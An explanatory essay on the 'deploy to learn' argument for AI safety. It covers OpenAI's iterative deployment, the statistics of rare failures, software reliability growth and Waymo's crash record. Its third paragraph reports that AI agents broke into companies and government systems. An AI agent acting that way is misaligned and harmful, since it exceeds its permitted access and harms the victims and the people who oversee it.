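# Does real-world deployment data make AI systems safer over time?

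## What do developers claim when they say they deploy in order to learn?

Companies that build AI systems release them with faults, some of which they know about. A common defence is that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn from any laboratory test, and use those lessons to make the system safer. The full deploy-to-learn claim is that releasing a system and learning from its use makes it, or its successors, safer than holding it back would.

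The best-known version of this idea comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which calls it iterative deployment. OpenAI means releasing systems in steps and using what it learns at each step to make the next one safer. Developers learn from deployment data, the records of a system in real use. Driverless cars produce driving logs. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees next, produce mostly clicks and viewing times, and chat models produce conversations, ratings and incident reports.

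Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a very strong version of the claim on 18 November 2026. Some of the company's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had earlier broken into several companies and into government systems. According to a Chinese report of the event, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), Altman called those incidents part of a learning process and described contact with reality as the only known way to make the technology safe. In the same appearance, he also said that the moment called for more caution, as reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026). The two remarks are compatible, provided somebody can say what was learned from the contact with reality and whether it justified the break-ins.

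### The learning loop

In an invented example, a company runs a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. Children's paracetamol syrup comes in two strengths, one about twice as concentrated as the other. The assistant sometimes tells a parent who has the stronger syrup to give the volume meant for the weaker one, so the child gets about twice the right dose.

Use makes this assistant safer only if several steps happen in order. Parents have to ask the question. Someone has to detect the error, which means noticing that an answer was wrong and telling the company. Engineers then have to diagnose the fault, which might be that the assistant never asks which bottle the parent has. They have to change the assistant so that it asks, test the new version on a range of dosing questions, and release it. Afterward, they have to keep counting wrong doses to check that they have stopped.

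Any of these steps can fail. The stronger syrup may be so uncommon that no parent mentions it in the first year. A parent whose child sleeps off the extra dose never learns that anything went wrong, and may give the answer a thumbs-up for being quick and clear. Engineers can settle on the wrong cause, such as an odd phrasing in the one conversation they saw. Their fix may work for paracetamol but leave the assistant confusing two strengths of ibuprofen, or it may make the assistant refuse every question about doses, so that parents guess. If the test reuses the complaint's wording, a fix that works only for that wording will pass. The fixed version may also never reach customers whose apps still run on the old model.

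The final check, whether the repair worked, is easy to skip and hard to do well. Suppose the mistake turned up once in 10,000 dosing conversations. Even without a repair, a week with 5,000 such conversations would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing no wrong dose, so one clean week after the repair is weak evidence that it worked. The fault may also come back when the company trains its next model. The company won't detect such a recurrence, the return of a known type of failure after the developer has declared it fixed, if it has stopped counting wrong doses.

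A footnote to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes one real example of part of this loop. People running influence operations had previously written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of text its language model GPT-3 would generate. A pilot study of long-form writing then showed that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies, and staff began to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger. Experience with users had corrected a safeguard based on a guess, but OpenAI did not report whether the harm then fell.

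### What has to be counted

A serious failure is one that causes or nearly causes grave harm, such as a severe injury, encouragement of self-harm or a damaging unauthorised action. A dangerous overdose of syrup would qualify, but the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy would not. Most deployment data concern the common case, a situation that occurs often enough for ordinary use to supply many examples. Tail risk is the risk from situations that are each very rare but may, alone or together, cause much of the harm. A product can keep improving in the common case, as its users may rightly say, while its tail risk stays the same.

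Raw counts of failures mislead when use is growing. If wrong doses rise from 10 to 20 a year while dosing conversations rise from 100,000 to 400,000, the rate has halved, but twice as many children have had too much medicine. Calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which one counts failures, such as miles driven, videos viewed or conversations held. It also helps to have a benchmark rate, the rate of the same failure in a comparison group, because an assistant that has halved its error rate may still be worse than a pharmacist. For driverless cars, the comparison group might be human drivers on the same kinds of streets, and for the syrup, it might be parents who ring a pharmacist.

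### Two uses of deployment data

Developers use these records both to find faults to fix and to train their models, and OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes both uses. OpenAI offers its most capable models through its own services, which lets staff monitor for misuse, act on it and build safeguards against the misuse that actually occurs. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it, and that answers users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for making its model GPT-4 more factual.

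One well-documented double dose is enough for engineers to start looking for the fault that caused it. Training needs many scored examples, because it works by making high-scoring answers more likely across the board. The score often comes from a proxy signal, which is something easy to record, such as a click or a thumbs-up, that stands in for what the developer wants. Training on the grateful parent's thumbs-up for the wrong dose pushes the assistant towards more answers of that kind. So a finding that training on usage made a product more popular, or more accurate on average, is weak evidence that anybody found and removed a dangerous fault.

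### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

OpenAI's practice goes back to 2019 and GPT-2, a model whose writing could sometimes pass for human work. The company was worried about malicious use, so it held back the full model at first and released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in February to about 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, calls this staged release and says the pauses gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

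Staged release makes one system available in steps, and much of the learning can come from researchers who study it between steps. Iterative deployment releases a series of different systems and relies on learning from their ordinary use. Either can go wrong for mundane reasons, such as a leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

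In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that findings from its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, could change its plan to release the largest version. In November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and released the largest version, while acknowledging that it could not be aware of all threats. This was a serious limitation, because anyone could download GPT-2 and run it without OpenAI seeing how they used it.

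From June 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and gave developers access through an interface, so it could watch what they did. The 2022 lessons came out of that period and contain more concrete evidence than any of OpenAI's other statements of the doctrine. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with its coding model Codex, for malware. It stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies.

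OpenAI concluded from this that deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have. The surprise seems genuine, but OpenAI described no attempt to find these abuses by testing, so it is unclear whether research could have taught the same lesson. OpenAI also wrote that its approach had reduced various harms "compared to a more hands-off approach". That compares a released model that staff watch with a released model that they neglect, and leaves out the option of not releasing the model.

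In April 2023 OpenAI argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40 per cent more likely to produce factual content. Neither figure measures the rate of harm among users. OpenAI had also spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the use of earlier models and how much from laboratory work.

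By March 2025, OpenAI had backed the argument with a theory of AI progress. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any task a person can. In a "discontinuous world", AGI arrives as a sudden jump, and developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. In a "continuous world", AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

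The value of learning from deployment depends a good deal on how much changes between releases. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and that OpenAI's next system might differ greatly from its last. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Even if progress is smooth on average, a particular safeguard may stop working between one model and the next.

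### Brundage's objection

The 2025 statement used GPT-2 as its example of discontinuous thinking. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who is listed first on the 2022 lessons, objected within days. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, in posts that TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. By Brundage's account, this approach did not depend on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

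Brundage also objected to judging the decision by hindsight. Brundage granted that an immediate full release would probably have been all right, but argued that this did not make it responsible given what OpenAI knew at the time. Brundage worried that if the company now remembered its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, people inside it who raised concerns would look alarmist and would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to delay a release.

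The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. GPT-2 came out in four sizes, with research between releases and a stated possibility of changing the plan, which is very close to iterative deployment. OpenAI's version also has some support. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build AGI will need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating one. That does make GPT-2 a rehearsal for AGI, but OpenAI could have wanted a rehearsal without believing that AGI would arrive suddenly. OpenAI also seems to have softened the passage after publishing it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2; the page now has "outsized" and "initially didn't release".

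Mowshowitz broadly supports iterative deployment for present systems, provided developers use it partly to work out when to stop. This condition matters in practice for the same reason as Brundage's complaint. A developer who concludes only that caution was unnecessary after each uneventful release will release faster each time, whatever the tail risk.

OpenAI's more recent statements partly meet that condition. In September 2026, Altman said that companies should be ready to slow down or even stop if they could not proceed safely (赵, *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*). He also compared AI with aviation, which he said became safe through accident reporting and federal regulation as well as accumulated experience. The same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues,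 well before the public uses the model. The company has not given up the older argument. In July it said that argument was reinforced by its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes failures that OpenAI's tests had missed and limited internal use exposed.

### Four claims in one

The deploy-to-learn claim bundles together four statements that need different evidence.

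1. Use reveals failures that testing misses. Support for this consists of failures that turned up in use, together with a record of what testers had looked for beforehand.
2. Developers repair the failures that use reveals. This calls for a diagnosis, a repair that works beyond the original complaint, and a long enough watch for recurrence.
3. The repairs lower the rate of serious harm. Only counts of serious failures over a known exposure can show it, ideally beside a benchmark rate. Average quality scores will not do, because the common case dominates them.
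4. The gain exceeds what the developer could have had without release. Here the evidence has to address the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the release, for example if the same effort had gone into testing.

OpenAI's published case has good evidence that deployment uncovers failures, but much less on rates of harm. In 2022 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, which are the kind of figures needed to measure those rates. Its claims about the counterfactual rest mostly on conviction. A fair comparison would also have to subtract the harm users suffer while the developer is learning. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully mitigated it. Subtracting harm in this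 way doesn't work if a single failure can cause irreversible damage.

OpenAI usually also claims that society needs time to adapt to more capable AI. It called this crucial in its 2023 text, and its 2025 statement lists it beside learning about safety and spreading the benefits of AI. The claim may well be true, but it is about people and institutions. They can adapt without AI becoming safer, and vice versa. For example, a school might start setting essays in class because its pupils use ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT never becomes any safer.

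## How much can ordinary use reveal about rare failures?

In the invented case of the medicines assistant, a week of 5,000 dosing conversations with no wrong dose was weak evidence that the repair had worked. We can calculate how weak with a simple rule that applies to any product whose serious failures are rare.

Suppose each use of a product fails independently with probability p. The chance that n uses in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. A long run without failures is unlikely if p is high, so such a run is evidence against high values of p. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have given the run less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is about 3/n.

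After the clean week, the upper limit on the assistant's failure rate is 3 in 5,000. Before the repair, the wrong dose had turned up once in 10,000 conversations, so the clean week doesn't rule out that the repair made it several times more common. The company would need 30,000 clean conversations, six weeks' worth, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than it was before the repair. For a failure that happens once in 100 million conversations, it would need 300 million.

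### How far a car must drive without killing anyone

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had counted more than 270 million driverless miles.

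Showing that self-driving cars are safe takes the fewest miles if there are no deaths, but real cars will have some fatal crashes. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, because a count of random events typically varies by about its square root. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, if the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the cars are only 5 per cent safer, it takes 215 billion.

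Testing a system's injury rate takes far less driving than testing its fatality rate. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate no worse than that, and 161 million miles could show a 20 per cent improvement. An injury record can therefore become persuasive years before a fatality record does, but it is a poor substitute if fatal crashes happen in different situations from those that cause milder injuries.

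Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". Their calculation is about proving safety, and a fleet could become safer with every repair even if nobody could demonstrate it. They also thought that pilot studies on real roads might be an essential step, because uncertainty would remain after every other kind of test. But the same calculation implies that a developer's claim to have lowered the death rate through repairs would be hard to verify, because for a long time the record would look much the same even if the claim were false.

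### Why a repair weakens the earlier record

The 3/n rule assumes that all n uses were of the same product. A developer who deploys a product to learn from its use keeps changing it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Gaining confidence in a repair from experience alone requires running the repaired software for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure.

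Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, with 25 million miles on each of 11 software versions. The latest version's miles alone put an upper limit on its death rate of 3 in 25 million, or 12 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the human rate. Pooling the miles doesn't solve this, because the pooled figure limits only the average across versions. Ten flawless versions followed by one that was 11 times as deadly as a human driver would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing those miles without a death.

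If engineers change one small, well-understood part of a system, most of the evidence from earlier versions still applies. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument for conventional machines, provided engineers can show that the new part is better than the old one and doesn't disrupt the rest of the machine. They trust it much less for software, where a small edit can affect distant parts of the program. The argument is weaker still for large neural networks, because retraining can change their behaviour in situations the engineers weren't considering.

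Past miles are also a good guide to future safety only if the future miles are similar. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be much more reliable for some users than for others. Likewise, a car's clean record on dry roads is weak evidence of how safely it will drive on ice.

Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give roughly even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To be confident after so short a test that it will run for a million hours, the observer must have been nearly confident of that beforehand, for other reasons.

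### Ten common faults and 10,000 rare ones

Developers can learn from failures as well as from a clean record. A toy model shows which failures they can learn about this way.

Suppose a product has ten common faults, each causing a failure once in 10,000 uses, and 10,000 rare faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. In a million uses, each common fault causes about 100 failures, for a total of about 1,000. Each rare fault has only a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure, but together the rare faults cause about 100. If staff notice every failure, find its cause, and perfectly repair all the faults they have seen at the end of the million uses, they remove all ten common faults and about 100 of the rare ones. The remaining 9,900 rare faults cause about 99 failures in the next million uses, compared with 1,100 failures from all faults in the first million.

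The developer can truthfully announce that failures have fallen by 91 per cent, but rare failures have fallen by 1 per cent, from about 100 to about 99. If a common failure does one unit of harm and a rare failure does 100, total harm fell by 10 per cent, from 11,000 units in the first million uses to 9,900 in the second.

More use would expose more of the rare faults, but slowly. After n uses, the share of them that have caused at least one failure is 1 − e^(−n/100,000,000), so the developer would need about 69 million uses to find half of them, or 5,000. Each of these faults is discovered only when it causes a serious failure, so finding 5,000 would take at least 5,000 serious failures.

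Rare faults appear sooner in larger services. If a chat service handles 100 million conversations a day, a fault that strikes once in 100 million conversations occurs about once a day on average. A fault that strikes once in 100 billion conversations would take nearly three years, on average, to appear for the first time.

Perfect detection was also a generous assumption. If staff notice only one failure in ten, they will still find all the common faults, because each one gives them about ten chances per million uses. But they will find only about ten of the rare faults instead of 100. The headline improvement would still be 91 per cent, so it would not show that staff were finding rare faults at a tenth of the rate.

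Repairs can also introduce new faults. Fixing 100 rare faults prevents about one failure per million uses, so a single bad repair that causes one failure per million uses cancels the gain.

### When one repair covers many faults

The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that each repair removes exactly one fault. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, defends that assumption. It argues that the real world varies along so many dimensions that it contains an enormous number of unusual situations, each different in kind, so fixing how a system handles one doesn't help with the rest. The essay concludes that repeated feedback and improvement will never bring the failure rate close to zero.

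Suppose instead that the rare faults come in families with a shared cause, that one repair fixes a whole family, and that the rest of the model stays the same. With 100 families of 100 faults, each family causes a failure once in a million uses on average, so a million uses have a 63 per cent chance of exposing any given family.

| Rare faults that one repair removes | Fall in rare failures | Fall in total harm |
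|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

How much learning from use improves safety depends largely on how many other failures each repair prevents, a number developers seldom publish. If each repair fixes a thousand faults, almost no risk from this tail of rare failures remains, but repairing faults one at a time barely reduces it.

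Near misses can have the same effect as families. If each rare fault causes 100 harmless near misses for every serious failure, and staff catch the near misses and repair the faults, then a million uses again exposes 63 per cent of the rare faults, mostly without hurting anyone. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a similar safety argument for driverless cars, in which the developer monitors unusual situations aggressively and responds to near misses before a similar situation causes a loss. They add that such an argument must account for edge cases that occur together. A power cut could confront hundreds of cars with the same dark traffic lights within a few minutes, leaving no time to learn from the first near miss before the second car arrives.

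### Koopman's heavy tail

The best-known version of this argument for roads comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would expose each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers would fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The same testing would expose only 1 per cent of them, and fixing all of those would increase the distance between surprises from one million miles to 1.01 million.

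Koopman suspects that real roads are more like the second case. He calls this a heavy tail, meaning that the tail risk is spread over so many kinds of situation that most of them are probably missing from the records. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. The slides rightly put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", because the shape of the real distribution is an empirical question that his example can't settle. The difficulty doesn't depend on a special distribution, since the developer in the toy model hardly reached the rare faults even though they were all equally rare.

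Some rare situations are bizarre. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a disco ball somewhere other than a dance floor. Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, is more worrying because it describes rare combinations of ordinary things, such as a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A car could have encountered thousands of people, poles and stop signs and still get this wrong.

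### Estimating how much is still unseen

Koopman's two cars start with the same failure rate, so a developer can't tell them apart by counting failures, but can by checking how often the same kinds of failure repeat. In a billion miles without repairs, each car meets about 1,000 surprises. The first car meets 100 kinds about ten times each, while nearly all of the second car's surprises happen only once.

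The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. Suppose a log contains N failures, sorted into types, and N₁ of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a type not yet in the log is N₁/N. To see why, imagine that one failure, picked at random from the log, hasn't happened yet. Its type would be new only if no other failure in the log shared it, which is true of N₁ of the N failures.

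Suppose that the medicines assistant has given 200 wrong answers, and that 30 of them are the only examples of their type. The estimated chance that the next wrong answer will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15 per cent. Suppose also that 20 of the 200 were dangerous, and that 16 of those were the only examples of their type. The estimated chance that the next dangerous answer will be of a new type is then 16/20, or 80 per cent. These estimates suggest that the company has recorded the types of mistake behind most wrong answers, but not those behind most dangerous ones. The estimate for dangerous answers is rough because it rests on only 20 cases, and having few cases is the usual problem with serious failures.

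A developer can also raise or lower the estimate by changing how it sorts failures into types. If every wrong dose counts as one type, few types appear only once, but if each drug and each wording counts separately, nearly every failure is new. A sensible type is the set of failures that a single repair would prevent, which returns to the question of how failures group into families. Repairs also distort the log. If engineers fix each fault the first time it appears, no type can appear twice, and the estimate will be 100 per cent even when few faults remain. The calculation works best on records from a period when the software did not change.

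### The record of conventional software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In 1984, E. N. Adams of IBM published data on faults in large software systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of these faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running.

Adams's data support deploying to learn in one respect. No laboratory will run a single machine for 5,000 years, but a manufacturer whose customers run 5,000 machines can expect to hear of a fault that rare in about a year. But Adams also found that, as in the toy model, most of the benefit of repairs came from a fairly small number of frequent faults, which users hit early in the software's life, and that repairs sometimes introduced new faults. He therefore thought that a typical user of mature software would do better to wait for trouble than to install every available fix as a precaution.

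Littlewood and Strigini give another example, from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the system could run for an estimated 289 units of time before the next failure. After 130, it could run for an estimated 1,054. Reliability had improved nearly fourfold, but total testing time had grown almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

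Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to estimate how reliable a program is now and how reliable it will become. According to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), one large group of these models treats failures as random events whose rate changes over time. In the Goel–Okumoto model, which is one of this group, the failure rate after time t is a × b × e^(−bt), where a is the expected number of faults at the start and b is the rate at which each fault causes a failure. The failure rate therefore falls exponentially towards zero.

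Field experience supports much of this. In its recommended practice on software reliability, IEEE, the engineers' professional association, expects software in use to improve exponentially as developers fix the defects users find. It cites a large operating system that took four years to become stable after its first release, and two years after later releases. Littlewood and Strigini grant that growth models can be used to predict the reliability of many programs accurately if the reliability target is modest.

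But the IEEE document also predicts that the improvement will plateau, and the toy model shows one possible reason. If the developer fixes each fault the first time it causes a failure, the failure rate drops from 1,100 per million uses to about 100 within the first 100,000 uses. Halving that rate then takes roughly another 69 million uses. Extrapolating from the early decline would wrongly suggest that failures will disappear almost at once. The Goel–Okumoto formula leads to this mistake because it gives every fault the same rate b. *Software reliability* reports an experiment that ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs. It found that the failure rates of individual faults differ so widely that many of the popular models of the day could not be right.

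That experiment suggested a better model, in which each repair divides the failure rate by a roughly constant factor. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this model to estimate how long it would take to reach the standard expected of life-critical aircraft software, which they put at a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One of the programs failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so each fault took about four times as long to find as the one before. The program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

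Butler and Finelli also considered running many copies at once. Without a growth model, 10,000 copies of a system that barely met the standard would run an average of 114 years before the first failure.

These figures don't transfer directly to AI products, because the aircraft standard is extremely strict. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving that Kalra and Paddock used is one death in about 3.7 million hours. Butler and Finelli's standard allows one failure in 10 billion hours, which is about 2,700 times stricter. A large fleet of cars can gather evidence about the driving death rate in a few years.

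Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers kept wrongly attributing to them a fixed limit on how much reliability could be demonstrated. By then, faster computers could simulate far more running time, although the doubt then became whether the simulation was faithful. They had also acknowledged in 1993 that very reliable software exists, as long service by many copies had shown. Their example was the Bell telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

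### Learned systems and families of faults

In conventional software, a programmer usually repairs a fault by editing the lines that caused it. Defenders of learned systems can fairly say that the old results may not apply to these systems. A driving model, for example, has no separate rule for each hazard. When engineers retrain it on one failure, they change how it responds to everything that resembles that failure, including situations that no car has met. If a wide range of situations resemble the failure, the faults come in large families, and the bottom rows of the table apply.

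Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it on rain or construction sites. A child in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest were at risk for the same reason, even though they seem like separate rare hazards. Training that fixed the problem would have protected both, and probably also other people in yellow whom the team hadn't thought of. Koopman conceded in 2018 that engineers could use road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and that this would help.

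The stop sign case is harder because the two scenes look nearly the same but require different behaviour, so a system that generalises from one to the other will make a mistake. Koopman also reports that retraining may fail to remove a fault. He suspects that this is a particular problem for end-to-end systems, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor readings to steering, because finding the training data that would correct a fault can be laborious.

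Neither example shows how large the families usually are. A developer could measure this by collecting a varied set of rare failures, retraining the system on half of them, and counting how many of the other half disappear. It would also need to count the new failures the retraining caused. If few of the other half disappeared, the developer would be fixing failures one at a time, regardless of what the theory of learned systems suggests.

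Engineers can also try to protect a system against situations it hasn't learned to handle. A car that detects an unfamiliar situation can slow down, stop, or ask a person for help. In the toy model, a safeguard that caught half of all rare failures, including unseen ones, would reduce them as much on its first day as the repairs made over 69 million uses. Robotaxi companies already rely on remote assistants in this way, and Koopman thinks the cars aren't viable without them except in tightly limited conditions. But the car has to detect when it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations missing from their training.

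## Have driverless cars become safer as they drove more miles?

Waymo publishes both its crashes and the miles its cars have driven, so its record is one of the few that can show whether learning from use lowers the rate of harm. The record can show how the cars compare with human drivers today and whether they have improved with experience. Only improvement can support the claim that deployment makes the cars safer, because a car that was very safe on its first day of service would still compare well with human drivers years later, even if it had learned nothing from its time on the road.

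### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

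To calculate the benchmark rate, Waymo divides the crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles. It then assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the injury benchmark by nearly half. Finally, it gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis spend most of their time, which tend to be dense areas where people crash more often. This last step, added in October 2024, raised the injury benchmark by 29 per cent and the airbag benchmark by 18 per cent, according to the company's release notes (Waymo, 2025).

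These adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo chose them, and each makes its cars look better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, provides an outside check. Federal rules required driverless-car companies to report almost any contact, including scrapes that no human driver would mention. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded incidents that were off public roads, weren't really crashes or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of these to the police, a figure that includes doubtful cases.

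Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. IIHS's president said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

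The difference varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there. Waymo's own data, by contrast, show their largest reduction in San Francisco, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues' figures for injury crashes alone implied a reduction of 76 per cent.

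Much of the disagreement is about how often human drivers crash. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS calculated. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains most of the rest, since the IIHS team averaged over the whole urbanised area, including its suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its taxis use. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but it makes the estimated reduction in crashes depend heavily on a model of where people crash.

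The IIHS study also isn't fully independent, because its mileage figures and crash descriptions come from Waymo. Those descriptions may be slanted. Jang (2026) found signs of this in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which used a language model to classify similar reports from all companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same text.

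### Empty cars and average drivers

A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often they injure somebody. Overall, 28 per cent of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44 per cent when the car was occupied. Raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion would shrink its reduction in injury crashes from 82 per cent to about 72 per cent. This estimate is rough because occupied cars may take different routes at different times from empty ones. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

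The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Comparing driverless cars with sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

Insurance claims are evidence that doesn't depend on police records. Waymo summarises two studies that involved the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The three methods have different weaknesses, but Waymo's rate of ordinary crashes on city streets is well below the human rate in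 all of them.

### The record since 2023

Most of this advantage already existed in 2023. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million driverless miles up to October of that year. It found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 2.80, and reported this as an 80 per cent reduction. By then, Waymo had driven less than 3 per cent of its June 2026 total mileage.

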